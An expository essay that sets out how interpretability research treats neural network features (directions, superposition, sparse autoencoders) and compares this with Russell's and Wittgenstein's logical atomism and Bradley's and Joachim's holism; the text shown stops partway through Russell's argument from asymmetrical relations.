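# Whether neural network features are logical atoms, and where holism explains more

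## How a neural network stores information and what a feature is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of the work in this field assumes that researchers can understand a network's internal states one unit at a time. Whether they can is a question of the same form as one that Bertrand Russell and idealists such as F. H. Bradley disagreed about. Russell held that the world consists of many separate facts about simple things, while the idealists held that we misdescribe a part when we take it out of its whole.

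A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Text or an image enters as numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then, in the simplest designs, replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each resulting number belongs to one neuron, and the whole list for one piece of input is the layer's activation. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each activation is a vector of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer.

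The weights come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit many examples. Engineers design the procedure but do not decide what any neuron will stand for, so they have to find that out afterwards.

### Neurons and directions

The single neuron is the obvious unit to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early studies followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. Studying single neurons is sometimes informative. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that detect curves. In language models, a single neuron can detect French text, though such a neuron may matter less in larger models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which switching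 off one such neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so we can infer little about the input from knowing that one is active. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another neuron, in a vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

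A network can have polysemantic neurons even when the properties it stores do not interfere with each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two properties along perpendicular lines, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both properties, but the properties do not interfere because their lines are perpendicular, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each neuron one property. In the residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which each layer of a modern language model adds its output), nothing in the design favors the neuron axes, so there is little reason to expect properties to line up with them.

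Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. A direction is a line in the space of activations, and the dot product measures how far an activation lies along it. The dot product multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in a vector of length 1 that points along the line, then adds the results. A neuron is the special case where the line runs along one axis. The best-known early evidence came in 2013 from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who did arithmetic on the word vectors a network had learned. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

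The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. On the account that Sharkey and colleagues give, it makes two claims. A network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. In symbols,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h is the activation, each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature on the present input. There is a practical reason to expect something like this. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a property that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a property in a more convoluted format would take several.

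The hypothesis has a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, and a strong version, in which all do. (Lewis Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" extends the claim to the network's whole computation.) The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a chosen direction to an activation often changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version now has several counterexamples, and Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the hypothesis is a "useful approximation that holds in some settings".

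### Superposition

A space of 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer of 1,000 neurons could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the origin of a plane and 120 degrees apart, can represent features A, B and C. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow. Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, with each of the other two.

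If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is A's arrow, and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. B and C are absent, so their readings should be 0. The literature calls these errors interference. The same ReLU operation as before sets the negative readings to 0, leaving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. This correction works at any strength of A.

When A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their arrows. A's reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, B's is the same, and C's is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The threshold correctly sets C to zero, but A and B are each read at half their true strength. The error can be worse when the strengths are unequal. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the threshold sets B to zero even though it is active.

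A better calculation could still recover pairs of active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue, and shows that each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture as long as a colour mixes at most two of them. If a colour can mix all three, different mixtures can fall on the same point, and no calculation can tell them apart. For example, a dark red (red at one third, nothing else) shares a point with a salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at two thirds). If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as if none were active.

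So the method needs sparse features, meaning features that are rarely active and therefore rarely active together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate two or more. If each is active on half of all inputs, that figure rises to 57%, and the scheme is close to useless. Both figures assume independence. Features that are individually rare but regularly occur together would collide far more often.

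Features can interfere with each other less in a large network than in a plane. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two overlap by 0.5 or more. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the corresponding minimum for the largest overlap (the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry) is only about 0.03. One active feature then produces a small false reading on many others, and raising the threshold slightly can remove most of this error. The errors become a problem when many features are active together, because they add up.

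Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can learn such an arrangement through training alone. They made artificial data in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a very small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them using dot products, an adjustable offset and a ReLU. The training penalised errors more heavily for features they had designated as important.

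With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, so the ReLU is essential to the result.

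The experiment showed that superposition can happen. But Elhage and colleagues had built its data from separate sparse features, and they thought it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons fit the hypothesis well, but they can also arise from rotated axes, as described above, and in networks that have more neurons than they need.

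### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the researcher knows the features in advance. In a trained language model nobody does, and the main tool for finding candidates has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder, in the first line, takes an activation h and computes a list z with one number for each latent, as researchers call the SAE's units. This is the readout from the three-arrow example: a dot product with a direction, an offset and a threshold. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction (a column of W₂), adds the results together with a constant b₂, and so produces ĥ, the reconstruction. Training looks for the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ that make the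 following quantity as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents and has a weight λ set by the researcher. The penalty uses total strength because a count of active latents, though a more direct measure of sparsity, changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Since the penalty also falls when latents are weaker, the SAE tends to underestimate their strengths. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every z and lengthening every direction to match. Later designs changed this method, for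 instance by keeping only a set number of the largest latents on each input.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer. According to Anthropic's summary, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 units. In 2024 researchers extended the method to commercial models. An SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. The researcher chooses the size of an SAE before training, and a larger SAE often splits one latent of a smaller SAE into several finer ones, so these totals are not counts of the features in a model.

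Training gives a latent a direction but no label, so researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what they have in common. The usual check is whether the description predicts where the latent will be active in new text. This check provides only limited evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the causal evidence that interpretability claims require, points out that a good prediction separates the contexts where the latent is active from those where it is not, but doesn't show what the latent does in the network. In one test that Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures.

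A latent is a product of the method, while a feature is a supposed property of the network. An SAE will return latents for whatever activations it receives, whether or not the network stores separate sparse features. Shi and colleagues use the word "latents" because the method has to show that they match the network's features. Latents also don't capture everything in the activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

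### Competing definitions of "feature"

Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of the word: a single neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's learned list, and a component of a circuit, which is a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. They attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They define a feature geometrically, as any line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin, and leave whether it means anything to be tested by experiment. Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour connected with it, but they allow it to be a curved surface.

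In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned but chemists had not discovered. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

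*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is the internal item that carries the content. For example, a model might represent the Golden Gate Bridge (a claim about content) even if it doesn't use a single direction to do so (a claim about the vehicle). To avoid part of the confusion, it is safest to use "feature" for the represented property and "direction" for the vehicle that, on the standard assumption, carries it.

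Features are attractive as units because of a further property, which Elhage and colleagues call decomposability and consider more important than linearity. An activation is decomposable if it divides into features that each mean the same thing regardless of the others' values. Without a property like this, they argue, people could reason about a network only by holding all of it in mind at once.

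## What logical atomism claims

Logical atomism is Russell's view that there are many separate facts about simple things, and that analysis can in principle reach those things. He introduced the name in a 1911 lecture and gave the fullest account of the view in his 1918 lectures, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, where he credited many of the ideas to a former pupil, Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein published his own, stricter version, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, in 1921.

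Logical atomism refers to both a method and a theory of what exists (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Russell's Logical Atomism*). The theory contains several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Analysis as a method

Russell's method of analysis starts from beliefs that nobody doubts but nobody can state exactly. His example was that there were a number of people in the lecture room, though nobody could have said precisely what counts as the room, a person, or being in the room. The analyst works back from such beliefs to a few basic terms and principles, then rebuilds the beliefs from them. The rebuilt version is clearer than the original but less certain, because it can be wrong in more ways. Russell therefore thought that much of the evidence for the principles comes from the results that follow from them. We accept the first principles of arithmetic,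 for example, largely because they imply truths such as 2 + 2 = 4.

Russell modeled logical atomism on his work in mathematics. Following Gottlob Frege, he defined the number three as the class of all trios. Two collections have the same number if we can pair off their members one to one. He then showed how to replace statements about classes with statements about the conditions their members satisfy. Together, these steps let us keep arithmetic without supposing that numbers exist as a separate kind of thing.

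Russell called numbers, classes and anything else that we can replace in this way logical constructions, or logical fictions. He also applied this to a desk. We observe only a series of similar appearances, so he defined the desk as that series and assumed nothing about a lasting substance behind it. He did not deny that such a substance exists, but he thought a theory with fewer assumptions was less likely to be wrong.

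### Facts and their parts

Russell called his logic atomistic to mean that he shared "the common-sense belief that there are many separate things". Monists, whose view he opposed, regard the apparent variety of the world as aspects of a single reality. Russell did not try to prove from logic that there are many things. When asked about this after the first lecture, he replied that logic does not settle the question and that the evidence for many things is empirical. But he wanted to refute the monists' arguments, which depended on whether a relation must have a basis in the natures of the things it relates.

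A complete description of the world must state facts as well as list things. The fact that Socrates is dead, rather than Socrates himself, makes "Socrates is dead" true and "Socrates is alive" false. The simplest facts are atomic facts, each of which consists of one particular with a quality, or two or more particulars in a relation. Particulars are whatever has the qualities or stands in the relations in these facts. Russell left it to observation to find out what they are, but suggested small patches of colour and brief sounds. If someone looks at a piece of chalk and says "This is white", the statement is an atomic proposition (one that asserts an atomic fact) only if "this" refers to the patch of colour the speaker sees, not to the chalk.

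A world might contain only two such patches, a and b, both white, with a to the left of b. The atomic propositions "a is white" and "a is to the left of b" would then each be true because of a different atomic fact. The fact that a is to the left of b has a, b and the relation as its components. These components alone do not determine the fact, because "b is to the left of a" has the same components and is false.

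Molecular propositions join other propositions with words such as "and", "or" and "if". The proposition "a is white or b is white" is false if both parts are false and true otherwise, and that is all it means, so Russell saw no need for a special "or" fact. He found negation harder to explain, and inclined to the view that a statement such as "b is not to the left of a" is true because of a negative fact.

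General propositions are about all or some things of a kind. "Every patch is white" is true in this small world, but it does not follow from "a is white" and "b is white", because those statements do not rule out a third patch that is black. We also need to know that a and b are the only patches. Russell concluded that the world contains general facts as well as atomic ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Russell cites a stronger claim from the second edition (1925) of Russell and A. N. Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. If we had all the true atomic propositions, and knew that we had them all, we could in theory deduce every other truth. Statements of belief are an obstacle because "Someone believes that a is white" can be true whether or not a is white, and in 1918 Russell could not say how to analyse it.

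### What makes the atoms logical

Russell explained the word "logical" in two ways. According to the philosopher Ian Proops's *Logical Atomism in Russell and Wittgenstein*, he meant in 1911 that the atoms need not exist in space or time. By 1918 he meant that we reach them by logical analysis rather than by dividing matter. He counted qualities and relations as logical atoms, although they are not pieces of anything. He excluded the atoms of physics because he regarded them as constructions, like desks.

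Russell's example was the word "red", used for one exact shade. Someone who has never seen a hexagon can learn the word from the definition "a plane figure with six straight sides", but nobody can learn "red" from a definition. We can correctly describe the colour by its wavelength, but that description does not give the meaning of "red", because people who know no physics still understand "this is red".

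Logical analysis can also reveal that a statement's structure differs from its grammar. The best-known case is Russell's theory of descriptions, which he published in 1905. "The present King of France is bald" has the same grammar as "Scott is bald", a subject followed by a predicate. But France has no king. If we listed everything that is bald and everything that is not, he would be on neither list, so it seems that neither the statement nor its denial is true. (The only conventional solution Russell had found was to suppose that the king wears a wig.)

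Russell's own solution was to break the statement into three claims: at least one thing is now king of France, at most one thing is, and that thing is bald. In symbols, with K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald":

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

In words, there is an x such that x is king of France, anything that is king of France is identical with x, and x is bald. Nothing is now king of France, so the statement is false. The English sentence "the present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean "it is not the case that there is exactly one king and he is bald", which is true, or "there is exactly one king and he is not bald", which is false.

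The phrase "the present King of France" is a unit of grammar, but no single part of the formula corresponds to it, and it does not stand for one component of what the sentence asserts. Russell thought the same was true of nearly all ordinary names. We can sensibly say that Romulus never existed, which would be nonsense if "Romulus" only stood for a man. The name must therefore be short for a description, such as "the person who founded Rome". The only true names Russell could find in English were words like "this" and "that", used for something the speaker is perceiving. When an audience member pressed him, he said that a speaker could keep using "this" for the same thing for about a minute or two.

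### A fully analysed language

A complete analysis of every statement would produce a language with one word for each simple thing and a combination of words for everything else. Russell intended *Principia Mathematica* to supply the grammar of such a language but not its vocabulary. He did not recommend the language for daily use. It would be intolerably long-winded, and its vocabulary would be largely private, because each speaker's names would stand for things in that speaker's own experience.

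Words in this language would get their meanings one at a time. Russell said that we need only be acquainted with a particular to understand its name fully. Understanding a predicate such as "red" requires slightly more, because we must understand what it is for something to be red. So understanding even this basic word involves understanding the form of a whole statement, "x is red".

Russell may not have expected only one such language to be possible. He pointed out that we could replace a quality such as red with a relation, by choosing a standard red thing and saying that other things match it in colour. He saw no logical or empirical objection to this, but no particular point in it either. The two vocabularies describe the same facts with different basic terms, and Russell gave no proof that either is the right one.

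### How firmly Russell held these claims

In the 1911 lecture, Russell said that he believed in simple beings, that complex things presuppose them, and that every simple entity is an atom. In 1918 he still held that analysis could reach ultimate simples "in theory, if not in practice". But when a member of the audience asked whether complex things must consist of simple ones, he admitted that analysis might go on forever. He did not believe that it would, but he gave no argument for this belief.

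In 1959 Russell cited that exchange to show that simples had never been essential to his philosophy. David Pears, in his introduction to Russell's lectures, objects that in 1918 Russell raised the possibility of endless analysis only to say that he did not accept it. On Pears's reading, Russell thought we have reached simples when we run out of definitions, which gave him an empirical reason to believe in them. Pears compares him to Columbus, who thought he had reached India when he was in the Caribbean.

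Russell's own account of the senses undermines the empirical reason. Proops points out that Russell counts anything a person can single out by attention as one object of sense. A person can attend to the patch of red presented by a leaf, and then to the leftmost part of that patch. So a thing we can name directly may have parts that we can also name, and the fact that we cannot define a name any further does not show that the thing it names has no parts.

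Russell was more cautious later. In 1922 he told a critic that "simpler" would be a better word than "simple". He would have been glad to reach the absolutely simple but doubted that human beings could. He insisted that we learn something by finding the constituents of a complex thing, even if those constituents are complex too.

In his 1924 essay "Logical Atomism", Russell still found it obvious that complex things consist of simples. But he said we infer simples as the limit of analysis and never experience them as such, and he thought that better logic might remove the need for them. A language whose basic words all stand for things of one type would not lead to error even if those things had parts, though it could not describe the parts. In 1948 he defined the "relatively simple" as whatever we do not know to be complex, and in 1959 he called the question of whether analysis reaches true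 simples unnecessary.

Russell said different things about the independence of particulars and of facts. In 1918 he held that each particular is self-sufficient, so that any one of them could have been the whole universe. But he never firmly said that atomic facts are independent, meaning that none of them implies or rules out another. In 1914 he wrote that one atomic fact might perhaps sometimes follow from another, though he did not believe it. In 1936 he mocked Wittgenstein's claim that atomic facts are independent, along with the claim that all deduction is formal, and remarked that "no one in fact holds these views".

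The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that Russell may have meant the weaker claim that atomic facts about different particulars are independent. In the world of two patches, "a is white" would then imply nothing about the colour of b, but it could still rule out "a is red".

Russell did come close to using independence as a working rule. When seemingly basic things appeared to be necessarily connected, he suspected that they could be analyzed further. For example, two pieces of matter cannot be in the same place at the same time. Russell thought this too tidy to have been learned from observation. He argued that it follows from how we define a piece of matter, and that the events from which we construct matter overlap freely.

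### Wittgenstein's stricter version

Wittgenstein expressed few of these reservations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Logical Atomism* (2004) sets out the main theses of the *Tractatus*. Every proposition has one final analysis, which shows how its truth depends on the truth of elementary propositions. Elementary propositions never contradict or imply one another. They consist of names combined directly, and each name stands for an object with no complexity. Atomic states of affairs are combinations of these objects.

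The independence thesis requires that, for any n atomic propositions, all 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsehood be possible. Suppose a and b are patches. "a is white" and "b is white" meet this requirement, since all four combinations are possible. If we add "a is to the left of b" and "b is to the left of a", there are 16 combinations, but four of them are impossible because they put each patch to the left of the other. Russell could count all four statements as atomic. Wittgenstein would have had to say that the last two need further analysis. He gave up the thesis in 1929, when he could no longer see how analysis would explain incompatibilities such as that between two colours at one point.

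Unlike Russell, Wittgenstein also had a reason for thinking that analysis must end. A defined word gets its meaning from the words that define it, so an unanalysed proposition gets its sense from its analysis. If the analysis never ended, the proposition would never acquire a sense. This shows at most that there are basic words, not that they stand for simple things. Wittgenstein gave a second argument to show that they do, but it is very compressed, so we will use Proops's reconstruction and an example to explain it.

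Suppose "Tower" names a structure made of one block standing on another. If the upper block had never stood on the lower, there would have been no Tower. Then the name in "Tower is in England" would stand for nothing, and the sentence would be neither true nor false. So whether this sentence has a truth value depends on whether another sentence, "The upper block stands on the lower", is true.

Wittgenstein's remedy was to analyse the name away. "Tower is in England" becomes "the upper block is in England, the lower block is in England, and the upper block stands on the lower". If the blocks are apart, this longer statement is simply false. (The pattern does not work for every predicate. If Tower weighs exactly four pounds, it does not follow that each block does. Proops thinks that Wittgenstein probably meant it only as an illustration.)

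But the blocks have parts too, so their names need the same analysis. Anything complex could have failed to exist, because its parts could have been apart. If everything were complex, even the names at the end of analysis would stand for things that might not have existed, and every sentence would lack a truth value in some possible circumstances. Wittgenstein held that a proposition with a definite sense must be true or false in all possible circumstances, so in that case nobody could say anything with a definite sense. But we do say such things, so some things must exist in all possible circumstances, and those things must be simple.

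The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Wittgenstein notes weak points in the argument. It assumes that a name stands for nothing when we describe circumstances in which its bearer does not exist. But "Socrates" still seems to refer to Socrates when we say that he might never have been born. The argument also assumes that a sentence that lacks a truth value in some circumstances has no sense. But "There is a crowd outside" makes sense even though it is neither clearly true nor clearly false in borderline cases, and Wittgenstein later accepted that vague sentences can be meaningful. So the argument gives a reason to want simples in a perfectly precise language, but it doesn't show that ordinary statements depend on them.

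Wittgenstein gave no example of a simple object in the *Tractatus*, though in June 1915 he had written in a notebook that patches in the visual field might be simple. When Norman Malcolm asked him years later about the lack of an example, Wittgenstein said that as a logician he had not thought it his business to decide which things are simple, because that was an empirical matter. He had expected analysis to reveal the simple objects, but he had no adequate way of telling when an analysis is complete. In 1932 he said he had been "confusing logical analysis with chemical analysis". He had assumed that a general statement already had a definite set of components that nobody had yet identified.

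Even in this strict version, the parts are not fully self-contained. Wittgenstein held that a name has meaning only in the context of a proposition. He compared the objects in a state of affairs to the links of a chain, which hold together without anything else to connect them. Interpreters disagree about whether his objects include relations. Russell counted a relation as one component of a fact.

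### The separate claims

Russell kept his method of analysis after he had stopped insisting on absolute simplicity, so the method does not require the whole theory. The theory itself contains six claims:

- Plurality: there are many separate things, and we can understand one of them without understanding all the others. Russell never gave this up.
- Independence: no atomic fact implies or rules out another. Wittgenstein asserted this in the *Tractatus*, while Russell at most used it as a guide.
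- Simplicity: analysis ends in things that have no parts or structure. The weaker version, relative simplicity, requires only units that we do not know to be complex.
- Unique analysis: each statement has one final analysis, so there is one correct list of basic things. This is Wittgenstein's claim more than Russell's.
- Fixed meaning: a basic word stands for the same thing in every statement in which it occurs.
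- Combination through relations: simple things make up facts by having qualities and standing in relations, so a list of the things does not tell us what the facts are.

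## What the holists claimed and how Russell answered them

Russell's simple things form facts by standing in relations to one another. F. H. Bradley (1846–1924), the most influential of the British idealists, had already argued that reality cannot have this structure. As Stewart Candlish explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley* (2002), Bradley held that reality is a single whole, which he called the Absolute, made up of experience that does not belong to any one mind. Russell learned philosophy in this tradition and rejected it in 1898.

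### Bradley's regress

In *Appearance and Reality* (1893), Bradley considers a lump of sugar, which is white, hard and sweet. The lump is not any one of these qualities, because sweetness alone is neither white nor hard. It is also not just the three together, because a list of qualities leaves out whatever makes them one thing. But we find nothing in the lump besides its qualities. The natural answer is that the lump is its qualities standing in a certain relation, so Bradley asks what it means for one quality to stand in a relation to another.

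If the relation between the whiteness and the hardness belonged to the whiteness alone, it would not connect the whiteness with anything. If it belonged to each quality separately, there would be two attributes and still no connection. If the two qualities shared it as a common property, Bradley could not see what would keep them distinct. The remaining option is to treat the relation as an independent thing alongside the qualities.

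This option leads to the regress. Call the qualities A and B and the relation R. If R is a further item, something has to connect R with A and B. If a second relation does this, something has to connect the second relation with the items we already had, and so on. Every step adds an item and leaves the original question unanswered. Bradley compared the relation to a link that joins two other links but has two ends of its own, each of which needs a fresh link. (Wittgenstein's chain, whose links hold together without anything else, amounts to a refusal to take the first step.)

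Bradley then argued that qualities cannot exist without relations either. If A and B are two qualities, they must differ. If the difference lies between them, it is a relation. If it lies inside A, then A contains both its own quality and its otherness from B, and these two must also differ from each other. Bradley allowed that a creature might have a single unbroken feeling with no relations in it, but it would not experience distinct qualities.

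Yet Bradley thought qualities were as unintelligible with relations as without them. A quality A must already be something if it is to stand in a relation. But A is also distinct from another quality, B, only because of the relation between them. So A has two sides, one that supports the relation and one that results from it. Some relation must hold these sides together within A, so each of them has two sides as well, and the quality divides without end.

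Bradley concluded that any thinking in terms of things and relations gives us "appearance, and not truth". He called such thinking a practical compromise that we need but cannot justify.

The first regress starts only if a relation is one more thing that needs attaching to the things it relates. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought this assumption so obviously wrong that he called the argument one "which would disgrace a child or a savage". Candlish replies that Bradley was attacking that very assumption. By "real" Bradley meant able to exist independently, and he used the regress to argue that relations are not real in that sense. On this reading, Bradley has a good argument against counting relations as independent things, but we can accept it and still believe that the sugar is to the left of the spoon. One can also say that relations simply relate, and that nothing further explains how.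 This answer was less comfortable for Russell, because he counted a relation as one component of a fact and so had to say how the components make up a single fact.

### The charge that analysis falsifies

One could object to Bradley that the separating happens only in our minds. We pick out the whiteness of the sugar by attending to it, but it was already there and already different from the hardness. Bradley replied that we only ever find distinct qualities as the result of separating them, and that we have no right to assume they could exist without that process. This shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that qualities depend on our separating them.

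Bradley made a related point about explanation. Suppose we can explain an effect by one property without mentioning the others that always accompany it. This shows that the particular character of the others makes no difference to the effect, but not that the first property could produce the effect, or even exist, by itself. Bradley had no objection to scientists ignoring whatever they don't need, but he called it "barbarous metaphysics" to conclude that the part they have studied is an independent thing.

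Bradley extended the charge to every judgment. In Candlish's example, "Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon" detaches the general from his army and the river from its location. "These apples are hard and sour" detaches the hardness from the sourness and both from the apples. Bradley concluded that no judgment is wholly true. A wholly true judgment would have to leave nothing out, but then it would be identical with reality and no longer a judgment about it. He held that some judgments are truer than others, so he could still say that "7 is greater than 3" is much truer than "oxygen is lighter than hydrogen".

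However, a sentence can leave something out and still be true. The sentence about Caesar omits his army, but it does not imply that he crossed alone. It misdescribes him only if his relation to the army is part of what he is. Bradley's charge therefore depends on the view that a thing's relations are part of what it is, and Russell concentrated his attack on that view.

### Joachim's theory of truth

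Russell's immediate target was Harold Joachim, a colleague of Bradley's at Merton College, Oxford. Joachim (1906), in *The Nature of Truth*, defended a coherence theory, which says that truth belongs to a whole system and not to single statements. The parts of this system must "reciprocally involve one another", so that each is what it is only because of the rest. On this theory, 2 + 2 = 4 is true as part of the complete system of truths but only partly true on its own. Griffin (2008), in *Bertrand Russell and Harold Joachim*, doubts that Bradley held a coherence theory at all.

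Russell published his attack in 1907 and reprinted most of it as *The Monistic Theory of Truth* (1910). In much of it, he tries to derive absurd results from Joachim's premises. He argues that if no partial truth is quite true, then the statements that make up Joachim's philosophy are not quite true either, and whatever we deduce from them may depend on the part that is false. He also argues that if each part of the system involves all the others and the whole, then each part is as complex as the whole, and it becomes arbitrary to say which contains which.

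Joachim also had trouble explaining error. Since he held that every judgment is partly true, he located error in a person's confidence that a partial truth is the whole truth. Russell objected that this makes error depend on the speaker's attitude rather than the facts. On Joachim's account, someone who confidently says that Bishop Stubbs wore bishop's gaiters is in error, while a monist who says that Stubbs was hanged for murder, but remembers that all such truths are partial, is not.

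Russell's last objection was that a system of false statements can be coherent, as in a good novel. Joachim held that only one system could be a complete experience. But we also experience novels, in that we grasp what they describe. To exclude them, Joachim needed experience to mean grasping what is true, which brings back the ordinary idea of truth he had set out to replace.

According to Griffin, the standard objections to coherence theories are now this one and Russell's more general complaint that the theory relies on an ordinary notion of truth it cannot explain. He thinks the objection about parts and wholes is less general, because someone could hold a coherence theory without Joachim's idea of a whole. Bradley answered Russell in 1909 that a true system must be comprehensive as well as coherent, and that no invented system could match the detail of the world we perceive. Samuel Lebens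 replies in *Russell and Bradley* (2017) that we would first have to know which world we truly perceive, so Bradley too relies on a prior notion of truth.

### The axiom of internal relations

Russell traced these difficulties to one premise, which he called the axiom of internal relations: "Every relation is grounded in the natures of the related terms." If this axiom is true, something in the nature of each related thing accounts for the relation. Everything stands in some relation to everything else, so a full account of any one thing would have to describe the whole universe. Any shorter account would leave out part of the thing's nature, which was Bradley's objection to analysis.

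Russell could find only two reasons for believing the axiom. One was the principle that there are no brute facts. Bradley had complained that if two things are related regardless of their natures, they seem to be related for no reason. Russell answered that a reason for a proposition should be simpler than the proposition, whereas idealists think simpler propositions are less true. This shows that the principle fits badly with the rest of idealism, but it doesn't show that brute facts exist, so someone who cannot accept them still has a motive for holding the axiom.

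The other reason was that if two things did not stand in their present relation, they would not be the things they are. Russell thought this argument relied on an ambiguity, which his ally G. E. Moore explained more clearly in 1919. Moore's example was that King Edward VII was the father of George V. It follows that anyone who was not George's father was not Edward. But it does not follow that Edward could not have existed without having that son. Idealists had inferred the second claim, which seems false, from the first, which is trivial.

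Russell also argued that the axiom implies that only one thing exists. He agreed with Bradley that difference is a relation. If A and B are two things, the axiom therefore requires their difference to have a basis in their qualities, so they must have different qualities. But the difference between those qualities needs a basis as well, and so on forever, so there can be no differences and hence no plurality. Bradley welcomed this conclusion, but Russell took it as a reason to reject the axiom, because a monist who denies all plurality cannot explain why the world appears to contain many things. He wrote that the monist's world "suddenly collapses like an opera-hat", and he repeated the line in *My Philosophical Development* (1959).

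This argument has a gap. As Griffin points out, a relation can have a basis in the qualities of its terms without being reducible to those qualities. Only a complete reduction would eliminate the relation. Russell noticed that the axiom could mean either that relations have such a basis or that they reduce to it, but he thought both readings had the same consequence.

### The argument from asymmetrical relations

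Russell's most important argument does not depend on the details of Joachim's system. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), he calls a relation asymmetrical if it cannot hold in both directions. "Taller than" is asymmetrical, because if Ann is taller than Ben, Ben cannot be taller than Ann. "Differs in height from" is symmetrical. Russell considers two ways of doing without relations and argues that both fail for asymmetrical ones.

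One way, which he found in Leibniz, is to replace the relation with a property of each thing. Instead of saying that Ann is taller than Ben, we could say that Ann is 180 cm tall and Ben is 170 cm tall. These statements settle who is taller only because 180 is greater than 170, and "greater than" is as asymmetrical as "taller than". If we try to replace "greater than" with properties of the heights, those properties will need an order of their own, and so on.

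The fact that the two heights are different does not alone determine which person is taller, because difference is symmetrical. Giving Ann the property of being taller than Ben does determine this, but that property involves Ben and contains the relation we were trying to remove.

In other cases there are no suitable properties. Two white patches may have exactly the same size, shape and shade, with one to the left of the other. Nothing in either patch, considered alone, shows which is on the left.

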